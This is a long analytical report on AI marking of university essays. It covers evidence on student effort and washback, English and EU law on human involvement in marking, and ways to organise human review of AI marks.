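The most important evidence against the disengagement claim comes from a field experiment that Ferman, Lima and Riva ran in 178 Brazilian public schools in 2019, before the current language models. The students were in their final year and preparing for the essay in the ENEM, the national university entrance exam. Some schools received a program that immediately marked and commented on practice essays using only AI. Others received a program that added marks and comments from human graders. The remaining schools carried on as usual.

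Both programs raised students' scores on the ENEM essay by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the human graders made no clear difference. If writing for software had discouraged students, the schools with human graders should have done better. Students in both groups also practised more and talked more with their teachers about their essays.

This result is stronger evidence than any of the online experiments because the study involved real students, lasted for months and ended in an exam that mattered to them. The software was much cruder than what universities have today. A vendor could reasonably cite the result as evidence that AI feedback helps students who would otherwise get very little feedback.

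The experiment supports adding AI feedback to a course that has a teacher, but it is weaker evidence about AI marking that counts towards a degree. The human graders were strangers, so their comments might not have made a student feel that anyone she knew had read her work. In every school, students could still discuss the essay with their own teacher. People would also mark the exam, so students were practising for human readers whichever program they used. The experiment did not test what happens when a student's final essay goes to AI and her teacher never sees it.

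### Writing to suit the marker

Students may also change what they write without working any less. This is an example of washback, the effect of an assessment method on how students study and write. It happens with human markers too. A student who hears that a lecturer likes recent references will add some. With AI marking, students usually don't know what the software rewards, so they have to guess.

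Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied how people present themselves when they expect AI to assess them. They ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. In one study, 513 people imagined that a college was assessing how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 out of 7, compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20, compared with 4.82) than those who expected a person. In another study, people ranked eight of their own qualities to win a place in a real research pool, and they ranked the analytical ones somewhat higher when they expected an algorithm to judge them.

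The participants apparently did this because they believed that AI values analysis above feeling. When Goergen and colleagues had them write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. People were therefore adapting to their own idea of AI, which could be wrong. A trainee nurse who has the same idea might cut the personal reflection from an assignment that rewards it.

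Participants in one of the studies also presented themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less inclined to make an effort when they expected AI to assess them. Goergen and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. Such a change would be especially unwelcome in essays, because AI already tends to under-mark the best work, and students who played safe would produce less of it.

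Goergen and colleagues found a smaller effect when they told some participants that AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final choice. The median score for ranking the analytical qualities was 18 with AI alone, 19 with AI followed by a person, and 20 with a person alone, where a lower score means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. A university might see a similar intermediate effect if it tells students that AI suggests their mark and a lecturer approves it.

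These differences are small, and they concern how people describe themselves. Making an essay more logical takes more skill than describing yourself as logical with one click. Governale and colleagues looked at actual essays and reported no change in style.

### Essays that fooled scoring engines

Older scoring engines sometimes gave high scores to repetitive or nonsensical writing. In 2001 Powers, Burstein and colleagues at ETS invited writing specialists and others to try to fool e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring engine. One got a high score by repeating a few paragraphs dozens of times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense that received high marks from commercial engines.

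Experts wrote these essays to expose the software's weaknesses, so they show only what students could have got away with. In 2020, Monica Chin reported in *The Verge* that a twelve-year-old American, whose online history course used automatic marking, had discovered he could get full marks by writing two proper sentences and adding a string of likely keywords. This is a single anecdote, but it is a clear example of washback, since the boy had learned how to get marks from the software instead of how to answer the question.

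A large language model would probably detect a string of keywords. Students could adapt in less obvious ways, for instance by using longer words, because AI marks tend to rise with vocabulary. Many students already ask language models for feedback on their essays, including essays that count towards their grades, according to OPRAISE. If the university marks with a similar model, a student has an advantage that the twelve-year-old lacked, because she can give a chatbot her draft and the marking criteria, ask for a mark, and keep revising until the mark rises. She may strengthen her argument this way, or she may only add features that the model rewards.

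### When AI writes and AI marks

Both kinds of behaviour could lead to a loop. A student who thinks no person will read her essay has AI write it. Her lecturer thinks the essay is AI-written and has AI mark it, and she then pastes the comments into her chatbot to get a better version. A Manchester Metropolitan student in OPRAISE's focus groups asked, "If both the students and the teachers are using it, then like, who's learning?"

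Some students write with AI and some teachers mark with it, but that doesn't mean that one causes the other. In a 2025 survby by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessments, and 18 per cent had put AI-written text directly into their work. Few teachers mark with AI, so most of these students were presumably writing for human markers. Deadlines, convenience and the wish for a better mark are enough to explain why students use AI, and a return to human marking would not remove any of them.

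The best evidence that AI marking would make things worse comes from Almog and colleagues' experiment, in which pasted text doubled when participants expected ChatGPT to judge their work. These participants may have felt that ChatGPT would not penalise pasting, or that a human judge would. Almog and colleagues mention a study in which human evaluators penalised cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, without being told to. In their own experiment, the fear of a human penalty would have been misplaced, because the graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades.

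The doubling is weaker evidence than it seems. Pasted text may not come from AI, since a careful writer might draft a caption elsewhere and copy it in. Only 29 of the 208 participants said that software might identify any of their captions as AI-written, even though they were offered a dollar if their answer matched the software's verdict. And 26 people pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, so the difference between the groups depends heavily on which group a few of them happened to be in. The workers also had no reason to get better at writing captions, whereas at least some students want to learn.

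No experiment here followed the full cycle from an AI-written essay, through AI marking, to the student's next piece of work. If a course reached that point, its marks could look normal, but they would mostly measure how well one model's writing met another model's marking criteria.

### How strong the disengagement claim is

The evidence falls well short of showing that students stop trying when AI marks their work. In the experiments that measured effort, nobody stopped trying. The clearest drop in effort was a 12 to 14 per cent reduction in writing time among volunteers who didn't care much about the cause. The Brazilian students did better with AI feedback than without it. It is plausible that less committed students would put in somewhat less effort and rely somewhat more on AI, but the evidence for this comes mainly from adults doing short online tasks for strangers.

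The effect could be smaller or larger among students taking a degree. They care far more about marks than about a bonus of a few dollars, so they may keep working whether a person or an AI marks their work. But performance pay didn't prevent the drop in effort in Abel and colleagues' experiment. A degree also lasts three or four years, long enough for a small loss of interest to become a habit or for the novelty of AI marking to wear off.

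A university could test, without deceiving anyone, whether students work less when they expect only AI to read their work. In one large module, it could randomly assign half the students to AI marking and half to marking by their tutor for a low-stakes assignment, and tell all of them which to expect before they start. Markers who didn't know the groups could then compare the essays, and the university could track attendance, who read the comments, and results on the next assignment. Until someone does this, the focus groups are good evidence that students want a person to read their work, but only weak evidence that they would work less without one.

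## What the rules count as a human decision

Regulators and universities in England generally insist that a human takes part in marking, and the EU requires human oversight of marking software. The rules are much less clear about what that person must do. For example, a marker can sign off a suggested mark of 67 in ten seconds without forming any view of the essay.

### Academic judgement in English law

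A student in England or Wales who has exhausted her university's complaints procedure can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint from OIA review "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so she can't ask the OIA to raise her essay's mark from 67 to the 75 she thinks it deserved. But the words "to the extent" allow the OIA to review the rest of her complaint, for example that the university skipped the second marking its own rules required.

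Section 12 does not define academic judgement. The OIA, the complaints body, defines it in its guidance *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". Marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally qualify. The facts of a complaint, the fairness of procedures, evidence of bias and an academic's opinion outside her own field do not.

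Jim Dickinson, who writes about students' rights, applies this definition to AI in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). His argument has four steps:

1. The law protects a mark from review because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view of it.
2. Whether an expert did so is a question of fact.
3. The OIA can review questions of fact.
4. A student can therefore dispute whether anyone formed a view, even though she can't dispute the view itself.

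If Dickinson is right, a university that lets AI suggest marks could lose a defence it has relied on for two decades. Having a marker sign off each mark would not necessarily preserve that defence, since people often defer to a mark they have already seen. But this is a commentator's argument, not a ruling by the OIA or a court.

The first step is the easiest to attack. The Act refers to "matters" of academic judgement, and the OIA's definition also concerns the kind of question at issue. The mark an essay deserves is a question for experts, however the university answered it. A university could therefore argue that the exclusion covers any complaint about a mark, even one that software produced. The student could reply that she is only asking for a lecturer to read her essay, which the OIA could recommend without judging its quality.

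The student's reply seems the better one, and some universities' own wording supports it. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* quotes a definition of the term based on the "professional and scholarly knowledge and expertise" that staff and external examiners use to reach a decision. A mark reached without that expertise would hardly fit the definition.

Dickinson's argument is weaker when the marker has read the essay, considered the AI's mark of 67 and agreed with it. The suggestion may have anchored her, but she has a view, just as a second examiner has one after seeing the first examiner's mark. The OIA doesn't assess how good an expert's judgement is. So a student might win a complaint by showing that nobody read her essay, but probably not by showing that the marker saw the AI's mark too early.

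### The case of the MBA dissertation

OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises the closest published case, in which an MBA student complained about dissertation feedback. The student found the feedback too generic to be useful, and an AI detection tool had indicated that AI wrote part of it. The university denied using AI. It explained that markers followed a standard template, and it could see no change of tone between the flagged passages and the rest.

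The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university had reasonably given more weight to the marker's account of the marking than to an unreliable detection tool. It treated the complaint about the quality of the feedback as a challenge to academic judgement, which it could not consider. It also noted that two people had marked the dissertation and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

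The decision fits Dickinson's distinction. The OIA was willing to examine how the university had handled the allegation about AI, though not the quality of the feedback. But because it accepted that the marker had not used AI, it didn't have to decide what would follow if they had. The complaint was also mainly about comments, and a marker can form their own view of a dissertation and still have software write it up.

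The case also shows how hard such a complaint is to prove. The marker's own account was the best evidence of how they had marked the work, and students can rarely contradict it. Dickinson points out that this changes when a university formally adopts AI marking, because the marker can no longer simply deny using AI. They would have to explain what they did with its suggestion.

A test case may be slow to arrive. The OIA reviews only a small number of complaints about AI, and it reports that almost all of them concern students' use of the technology. Few students complain about anything. Dickinson's *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity* cites research for England's university regulator in which only 8 per cent of students had heard of the OIA.

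The rules may also change first, because the OIA has consulted on a new scheme that it hopes to bring into force in autumn 2027. The draft describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. Dickinson thinks this helps students, but points out that the draft has a thinner list of what the OIA can review. The draft would also cut the time students have to complain from twelve months to six, which would matter to a student who learned only later that AI had marked her work.

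### Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker

Ofqual regulates GCSEs, A-levels and vocational qualifications in England, but not degrees. In September 2023 it told exam boards and other awarding organisations that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained that sole marking by AI does not meet its requirement for "a human based judgement". It was also concerned that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), published by the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, links the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking". Gateway also applies the ban to work that colleges mark themselves.

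Better AI could remove Ofqual's concern about unfairness, but the AI still would not be a person. In public, Ofqual has focused on performance. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not "yet ready" for sole marking because it makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. His comments suggest the ban could be temporary, but to lift it Ofqual would apparently have to change its rules as well as satisfy itself that the marks were accurate.

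Ofqual allows computers to mark answers without a person reading them if human experts have fixed in advance what each answer earns. It does not regard such software as AI. The experts make their judgements before the test, but most of the judgement an essay needs has to be made during marking.

The word "sole" is also open to interpretation. Williamson writes at one point that using AI as "a sole or primary marker" would break the current rules. That would rule out having AI mark everything while people check a sample. But Ofqual's 2024 policy mentions only a sole marker, and Williamson's working paper does not change the policy. She says regulators still have to decide how much human involvement is enough, which she describes as a key question.

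### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, permits AI marking but classes it as high-risk. Annex III's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" at every level of education. The European Commission's *Recital 56*, part of the Act's preamble, also covers systems that decide who gets into an institution or monitor students during tests. The Commission reasons that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career.

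Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias, which few laws do. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, and to override that output or decide not to use it. Under Article 26, a university using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell students that the system helps to make decisions about them.

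This is a duty to make good oversight possible, but a marker who knows about automation bias can still be influenced by it. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no similar rule for marks.

Some uses of AI in marking may fall outside the high-risk category. Article 6 exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk, including some that look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. The preamble's example is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading pattern. AI that checks human marks could therefore be subject to lighter rules than AI that suggests them, provided it does not profile the students.

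General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because classification under the Act depends on the use the provider intended. A university that turns one into a marking system may take on the provider's legal duties. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which had not been finalised by May 2026, include a section on evaluating learning outcomes.

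None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The Act won't normally cover a British university marking its students in Britain, but it would cover a campus in an EU country.

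### Data protection and automated decisions

The test in data-protection law is whether a person was involved in the decision at all. The law applies to marking because students' work is personal data. In Nowak (2017), a case brought by a trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are both personal data.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically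 in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

A fail or a degree class would probably count as significant, but a mark on a practice quiz probably wouldn't. UK data-protection law therefore doesn't prevent a university from letting AI alone decide a degree mark, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides these safeguards. The student's right to human intervention applies after the decision, so a human might not read her work unless she asks.

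Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Signing off a decision without considering it would not pass this test, but the law gives little guidance on what would. Organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Under more specific guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. For an essay mark, that must include the essay. These guidelines no longer bind anyone in Britain, but they are a sensible reading of "meaningful".

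The Court of Justice has taken a stricter view of suggestions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a vendor's suggested mark might be an automated decision if the university's markers nearly always accept it. No court is known to have applied the ruling to marking, and British courts do not have to follow it.

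The UK rules also give universities an incentive to describe even a quick check as meaningful human involvement. If a marker's click counts as meaningful, the student loses the safeguards for automated decisions and the university no longer has to provide them.

### What universities require

Universities have their own written rules, which differ in how much AI they allow. Buehler (2025), in *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*, presents Leicester as an example of universities that consider even AI-assisted marking unethical. He reports Leicester's view that an implicit teaching contract guarantees students assessment by "trained, human experts".

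The London School of Economics (LSE) is neutral on whether staff should use AI to help them mark. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) sets out rules for a pilot year in 2025/26, which excluded dissertations on taught courses. Staff may use AI to support their marking but may not let it determine a mark, and they must tell students when and how they use it. In one of the guidance's examples, a lecturer with over 100 essays judges how far each one meets the criteria and makes notes. Without uploading the essays, she then has Microsoft's Copilot turn her notes into feedback, which she revises.

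LSE's rule on reading is less firm. Educators should do the primary reading and assessment "except in specific circumstances", which the guidance does not list. LSE also refuses challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback "appropriately". If Dickinson is right, a student could still dispute whether the use was appropriate. LSE can apply this rule in its own appeals, but its interpretation of academic judgement does not bind the OIA.

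A strict policy also depends on whether staff have time to follow it. Buehler teaches at SOAS, another London university, where teaching assistants were offered pay for 28.8 minutes per script. When he marked a 3,000-word exam, it took him 37 minutes. He suspects that many academics already use AI quietly despite the bans, though he has no figures. Teaching assistants have a reason to do the same if reading every script properly means working unpaid.

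### How much reading is enough

The clearest rule on reading student work comes from vocational education. Two awarding bodies, City & Guilds and NCFE (in *Using AI with confidence*), tell assessors who use AI to "review all submissions in full" and evaluate its output critically. This would rule out approving marks from a summary or checking only a sample. It doesn't settle whether assessors must choose a mark themselves or only decide whether the AI's mark seems reasonable.

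Reading time could reveal which markers approve a mark without reading the whole essay. A SOAS union officer quoted by Buehler put average reading speed at 238 words a minute, at which a 3,000-word essay takes about 13 minutes. A marker who approves the mark after two minutes has almost certainly not read it all. But reading time alone wouldn't show whether a marker who spent 13 minutes was reading only to confirm the 67 on her screen.

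Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that Bauckham has called for legislation and regulation to make clear what AI may and may not do in qualifications. For essays, a useful rule would have to cover the order in which the marker works as well as how much she reads. None of the laws and policies described here expressly requires a marker to decide on a mark before seeing the AI's.

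## Ways of organising marking so that the human judges independently

A university can require its markers to decide on a mark before they see the AI's, even though the law does not, but the time this takes is an obstacle. Williamson points out that fully reviewing every AI mark removes the efficiency gain. Any time saved therefore has to come from dropping some of the human work, and some parts are safer to drop than others.

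### How many wrong marks a review leaves

Suppose an AI system gets a share e of marks wrong. Reviewers correct a share c of those errors, but they also spoil a share f of the marks that were right. The share of marks still wrong after the review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a module has 200 essays and the AI gives 80 of them the wrong mark (e = 0.4). The reviewers correct 40 of those marks (c = 0.5) but change 6 of the 120 right marks to wrong ones (f = 0.05), which leaves 46 essays with the wrong mark.

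For an essay, "wrong" could mean a different degree band from the one a panel of experts would agree on. An e of 0.4 is close to the rate at which OPRAISE found disagreement about bands at Cambridge, although human error probably caused some of that disagreement. The values of c and f are guesses, and the Greek experiment suggests that a c of 0.5 may be optimistic for essays.

If marking an essay takes 20 minutes and checking an AI mark takes 8, checking AI marks for 200 essays takes about 27 hours, compared with 67 for marking them without AI. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how accurately the same people mark unaided. If they would get 20 per cent of marks wrong, or 40 essays, checking AI marks saves 40 hours but results in six more wrong marks. If they would get 30 per cent wrong, checking AI marks is both faster and more accurate.

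A more accurate AI can make the review harmful. If the AI's error rate, e, falls to 0.05 and the reviewers behave as before, they correct five of the ten errors but spoil nine or ten of the 190 right marks. Reviewing improves the marks only when ec, the share of all marks that reviewers correct, is greater than (1 − e)f, the share they spoil, so a university needs to know both.

Eight minutes is also too short for an average reader to finish a 3,000-word essay.

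The table compares how much human time each arrangement would need for the 200 essays. It assumes 20 minutes for each full reading, 8 for each check, and 3 for a marker to reconsider her mark after seeing the AI's.

| Arrangement | Does the marker see the AI's mark before deciding? | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| People mark without AI | No | 67 |
| AI marks, and a person reviews every mark | Yes | 27 |
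| A person marks, then sees the AI's mark and may revise | No | 77 |
| A person and AI mark separately, and a second person reads one essay in eight | No | 75 |
| AI marks, and people re-mark a 10% sample | Not if the software hides it | 7 |
| AI marks, and people mark the 30% it is least sure of | Not if the software hides it | 20 |

On these figures, the arrangements in which a human judges every essay independently take longer than marking without AI. The faster arrangements either show the marker the AI's mark first or leave most essays unread by a human.

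### AI first, then human review

Ren, a tool built by three students at the National University of Singapore (NUS), drafts grades and comments for a teacher to edit and approve. The Straits Times' *How three NUS students built an AI tool* describes its use by Lee Boon Kee, a senior lecturer who set written work for 490 computing students. Producing finished marks used to take six weeks. Ren makes a first pass in five minutes, but the two figures aren't comparable because the second leaves out the human review. At eight minutes an essay, that review would take another 65 hours, shared among the teaching assistants.

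Lee values Ren more for its consistency than its speed. With one assistant for every 20 to 30 students, similar answers used to get different grades, and Ren gave the assistants a common starting point. Students benefit if that starting point is right, but assistants who all begin from the same suggested grade will tend to agree even when it is wrong.

Wong Eu En, one of Ren's founders, says that by the second or third assignment teachers typically accept 80 to 90 per cent of Ren's comments unchanged. Ren adapts to each teacher's style, which may explain the high rate. The rate would also be high if teachers had grown used to Ren and were checking less.

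British universities and colleges have struggled to keep up the review step. In 2025 Jisc, a non-profit body that supports their digital services, launched a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports early results from 38 institutions using three tools built for education (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic). Another part of the pilot used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) reports that ten universities were trialling Graide, which drafts marks and feedback for an academic to confirm.

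Jisc required human oversight wherever AI marked work or gave feedback. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that Jisc's initial findings called this "more complex than one might initially think" and included a warning that it may save academics no time in the long run. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) explains that the insights came from community sessions, feedback forms and one-to-one contact. They are therefore good evidence of what staff found difficult, but they don't measure how many wrong marks reviewers missed.

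### Human first, AI second

The software can hide the AI's mark until the marker has read the essay and recorded her own mark with a sentence of reasons, so that the AI doesn't influence her first judgement. If she gave 75 and the AI gave 67, she rereads the passages that earned the 75 and decides whether her reasons still hold. The software keeps her first and final marks, so the university can calculate the weight of advice and see which markers move towards the AI's mark.

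An article in Times Higher Education proposes a cautious pilot in which educators mark as usual and return the grades. Students who opt in then receive additional AI comments, which the assessor has reviewed. Because the grades stay the same, AI can neither distort them nor help to correct them.

If the marker may revise her mark, the second look can do harm, as it did when the pathologists abandoned correct answers to agree with the AI. A department could limit this harm by letting a marker change her mark only if she can name something in the essay that she had missed.

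A marker who has to enter her own mark before the software reveals the AI's may put less effort into it because she knows another opinion is coming. The software also can't ensure that she reads the essay before entering a mark.

### Parallel marking

In parallel marking, a person and AI mark an essay separately, and another person reads it if their marks differ by more than a set amount. Participants in the Jisc pilot considered this a more effective way to build in human judgement. The OPRAISE team also suggests that work could go to another human assessor when marks differ widely (University of Cambridge, 2026). According to FutureEd, ETS combines scores from its e-rater engine with human scores in live exams and uses e-rater alone only in practice tests.

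The threshold determines how many essays need another reader. If the gaps between AI and human marks in OPRAISE follow a bell curve centred on zero, a threshold of ten marks would send about one essay in eight to another reader at Cambridge and Nottingham, and one in three at Manchester Metropolitan. A lower threshold would catch more errors but require more reading.

The additional reader should see neither mark, since Murphy's examiners stayed much closer to a first mark when it was visible. Ideally she wouldn't know that the software had flagged the essay either, and a department could arrange this by also sending her some unflagged essays. The department can then settle the mark by comparing the two human judgements.

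Some designs average the human and AI marks instead, but the result still includes part of the AI's compression of marks. An essay that the marker gave 75 and the AI gave 67 would get 71. Williamson also warns that discrepancies may be more common for some groups of students, for example because of their language patterns, so institutions would need to monitor for this.

Parallel marking is poor at finding strong essays that a cautious marker has underrated, because AI tends to compress marks towards the middle of the range. If a marker gives 65 to an essay worth 75, the AI is likely to choose a mark near 67, and the small difference will probably not trigger another reading. A marker who rightly gives 80 to a brilliant essay, however, probably will trigger one, which takes time but does the student no harm if the new reader judges independently.

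Parallel marking can't save time compared with single marking, because one person still marks every essay. In the invented module, it would take 75 hours, compared with 133 if two people marked everything.

### Checking a sample

Massachusetts uses AI to score the English essays in its annual school tests, the MCAS. The state education department (DESE) describes the procedure in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grades 3 to 8, the system scores every essay and trained people also score 10 per cent of them. In grade 10, the system and a person both score every essay.

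In 2025 the system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The error came to light because the department releases preliminary results so that school districts can report problems, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-rated three of the essays. One score was out by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

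The department blamed a temporary technical issue, and Cognia, the company that runs the tests, had the affected essays rescored. Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score only 10 per cent might not be enough for high-stakes tests.

A larger sample might not have solved the problem. If people had scored a random tenth of the 1,400 essays, they would have read about 140. The department has not said whether any of those readings led anyone to suspect a fault. In a sample of 75,000, 140 errors would barely change the overall agreement between human and AI scores, so a reviewer who looked only at averages could easily miss them. Somebody has to follow up each large discrepancy, such as when the system gives a zero and a person gives a six.

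A university module is small enough that a sample can miss a serious error. If two of 200 essays have badly wrong marks, a random sample of 20 has only about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling also leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. In the invented module, where the AI gets 80 marks wrong, a sample of 20 would contain about eight of them. Even if the reviewers corrected all eight, 72 would remain. Williamson asks whether finding an inappropriate mark should lead people to re-mark every response. In this module it clearly should, but the re-marking would use up the time saved.

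### Sending the uncertain essays to people

Triage directs human effort to the work that AI is most likely to mark wrongly. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a very large example, in which a scoring engine marked 9.69 million answers in the state's reading and language tests. The process had four steps:

1. The engine scored every answer, using models that developers had trained on human scores for the same question.
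2. A statistical model estimated how likely each score was to match a final human score.
3. The system sent people the answers with the lowest confidence, answers with unusual features, and a random tenth of all answers.
4. People scored these without seeing the engine's score, and their scores became final.

People scored 28 per cent of the answers. Because they worked without the engine's scores, their judgements could both correct it and test it.

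The triage picked out difficult essays, but human raters found them difficult too. On essays the machine scored with low confidence, pairs of human raters gave identical scores 12 percentage points less often than on the random sample, and their QWK was 0.27 lower. A single human marker is therefore a less reliable corrective for these essays than for ordinary ones. Texas had two people score each essay it sent for human marking, and an expert settled the score if theirs differed by more than one point.

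The design would be hard to copy in a university because universities rarely have thousands of marked essays on one question. A lecturer could ask a language model how sure it is, but Williamson warns that such confidence measures don't necessarily reflect accuracy. If the AI confidently gives an essay too low a mark, a person will see that essay only if it is randomly sampled, so any triage system needs to include a random sample for human marking.

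Simpler rules can catch work that looks unusual, but they would not pick out an ordinary-looking essay with an undeserved 67. NZCER (2026) reviewed the automated scoring of New Zealand's national writing assessment and found six outliers that needed investigation. The qualifications authority says that new guardrails will identify essays with problems in their text, which it can then consider for human marking.

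Triage may also be unfair. Williamson points out that students whose work goes to people are in practice assessed on slightly different criteria from everyone else. Because the AI compresses the range of marks, a student might have a better chance of a very high mark if her essay is hard for the software to assess and goes to a person instead.

### Comments without a mark

A university can also use AI to help with comments while the marker decides the mark. For each criterion, FeedbackWriter, the tool in Lu and colleagues' trial at Michigan, highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, shows an assessment of whether the student has met it, and drafts a comment. The boxes for the score and the final comments start empty, so the teaching assistant has to insert a suggestion or write her own.

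The trial involved 354 students and 11 assistants, each responsible for one section of the course. For the first assignment, the researchers randomly chose some assistants to use FeedbackWriter, while the others used a matching screen with no AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Altogether the assistants gave feedback on 1,366 drafts, 703 of them with AI.

Students who received AI-assisted feedback improved their drafts by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for those whose feedback was written without AI. The AI-assisted feedback was longer, at 286 words compared with 157. The assistants took about the same time with and without AI, so the benefit was better feedback rather than less work. The groups' adjusted scores did not differ significantly on a quiz after the revision, which was graded by people who did not know which group each student was in.

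The improvement in drafts may be overstated because a language model scored them with the same method that FeedbackWriter used to judge them. Students who followed the tool's comments were therefore partly writing to suit the scoring method. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with the model's judgements in 84.6 per cent of cases, which is reassuring but doesn't remove the concern.

The trial also gives some idea of how well people check AI marking. The assistants overturned 11.3 per cent of the AI's judgements on individual criteria. Lu and colleagues treat the 88.7 per cent that the assistants kept as support for the AI's accuracy, but the assistants could see those judgements before deciding. The expert disagreed with about 15 per cent of the AI's judgements. If that rate held throughout the trial, about a quarter of the AI's errors would have gone uncorrected even if every change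 the assistants made was correct. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert and a small sample.

In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's. They also said the AI caught mistakes they would have missed, and that they thought harder when its judgement differed from theirs. These accounts are consistent with the better feedback, but people can't always tell how much a suggestion has influenced them.

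The assistants overturned about 0.7 judgements per first draft in the second assignment, compared with 4.7 in the first assignment. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, which they had refined with the instructors. Participants in the Jisc pilot similarly found that the tools performed better when staff wrote down exactly what they expected. Growing complacency can't easily explain the drop, because a different group was using the tool in the second assignment.

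Leaving a box empty for the marker to fill keeps only that one judgement independent. In FeedbackWriter, assistants had to choose each comment, but they could immediately see whether the AI had rated the criterion as met. A stricter version would hide this rating until the assistant had made her own decision. Alternatively, the marker could choose a mark first and then have AI expand her notes, much as in LSE's example. Student Voice AI, a company blog, reports that Jisc counts expanding educators' notes among the strongest uses of AI.

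### Planted errors

To use the formula for wrong marks, a university needs to know c and f. It can estimate both by giving reviewers some essays whose marks it already knows. Exam boards in England check human markers in a similar way, by mixing in scripts that senior examiners have already marked.

A department can test the people who review AI marks by using essays that two or three experts have marked independently before agreeing on the right marks. The software shows a reviewer one of these essays with a wrong suggested mark, such as 67 when the experts agreed it deserved 75, and records what she does. It also shows her some correct suggestions, to find out how often she changes them. The department restores the agreed marks before students see any results.

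A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often an individual reviewer catches mistakes. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, her true rate could be from about 26 to 88 per cent. If a department's reviewers together catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. The method is therefore better suited to testing a way of organising marking than to disciplining individual reviewers.

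The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A reviewer who notices a zero on a good essay might still miss a wrong but plausible 67. Departments should tell reviewers about the practice, though not necessarily which essays it involves, because secret tests could damage trust. Knowing about the tests might also make reviewers more attentive, and if so, the results would apply only while the testing continued.

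### Explanations, training and prompts to decide first

An AI's explanations can make its wrong answers more persuasive, although vendors often present them as a safeguard. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in difficult maze puzzles when they made its errors easier to spot. A marker can quickly check the AI's claim that an essay has no bibliography, but she has to read the essay to check a claim that its argument lacks originality.

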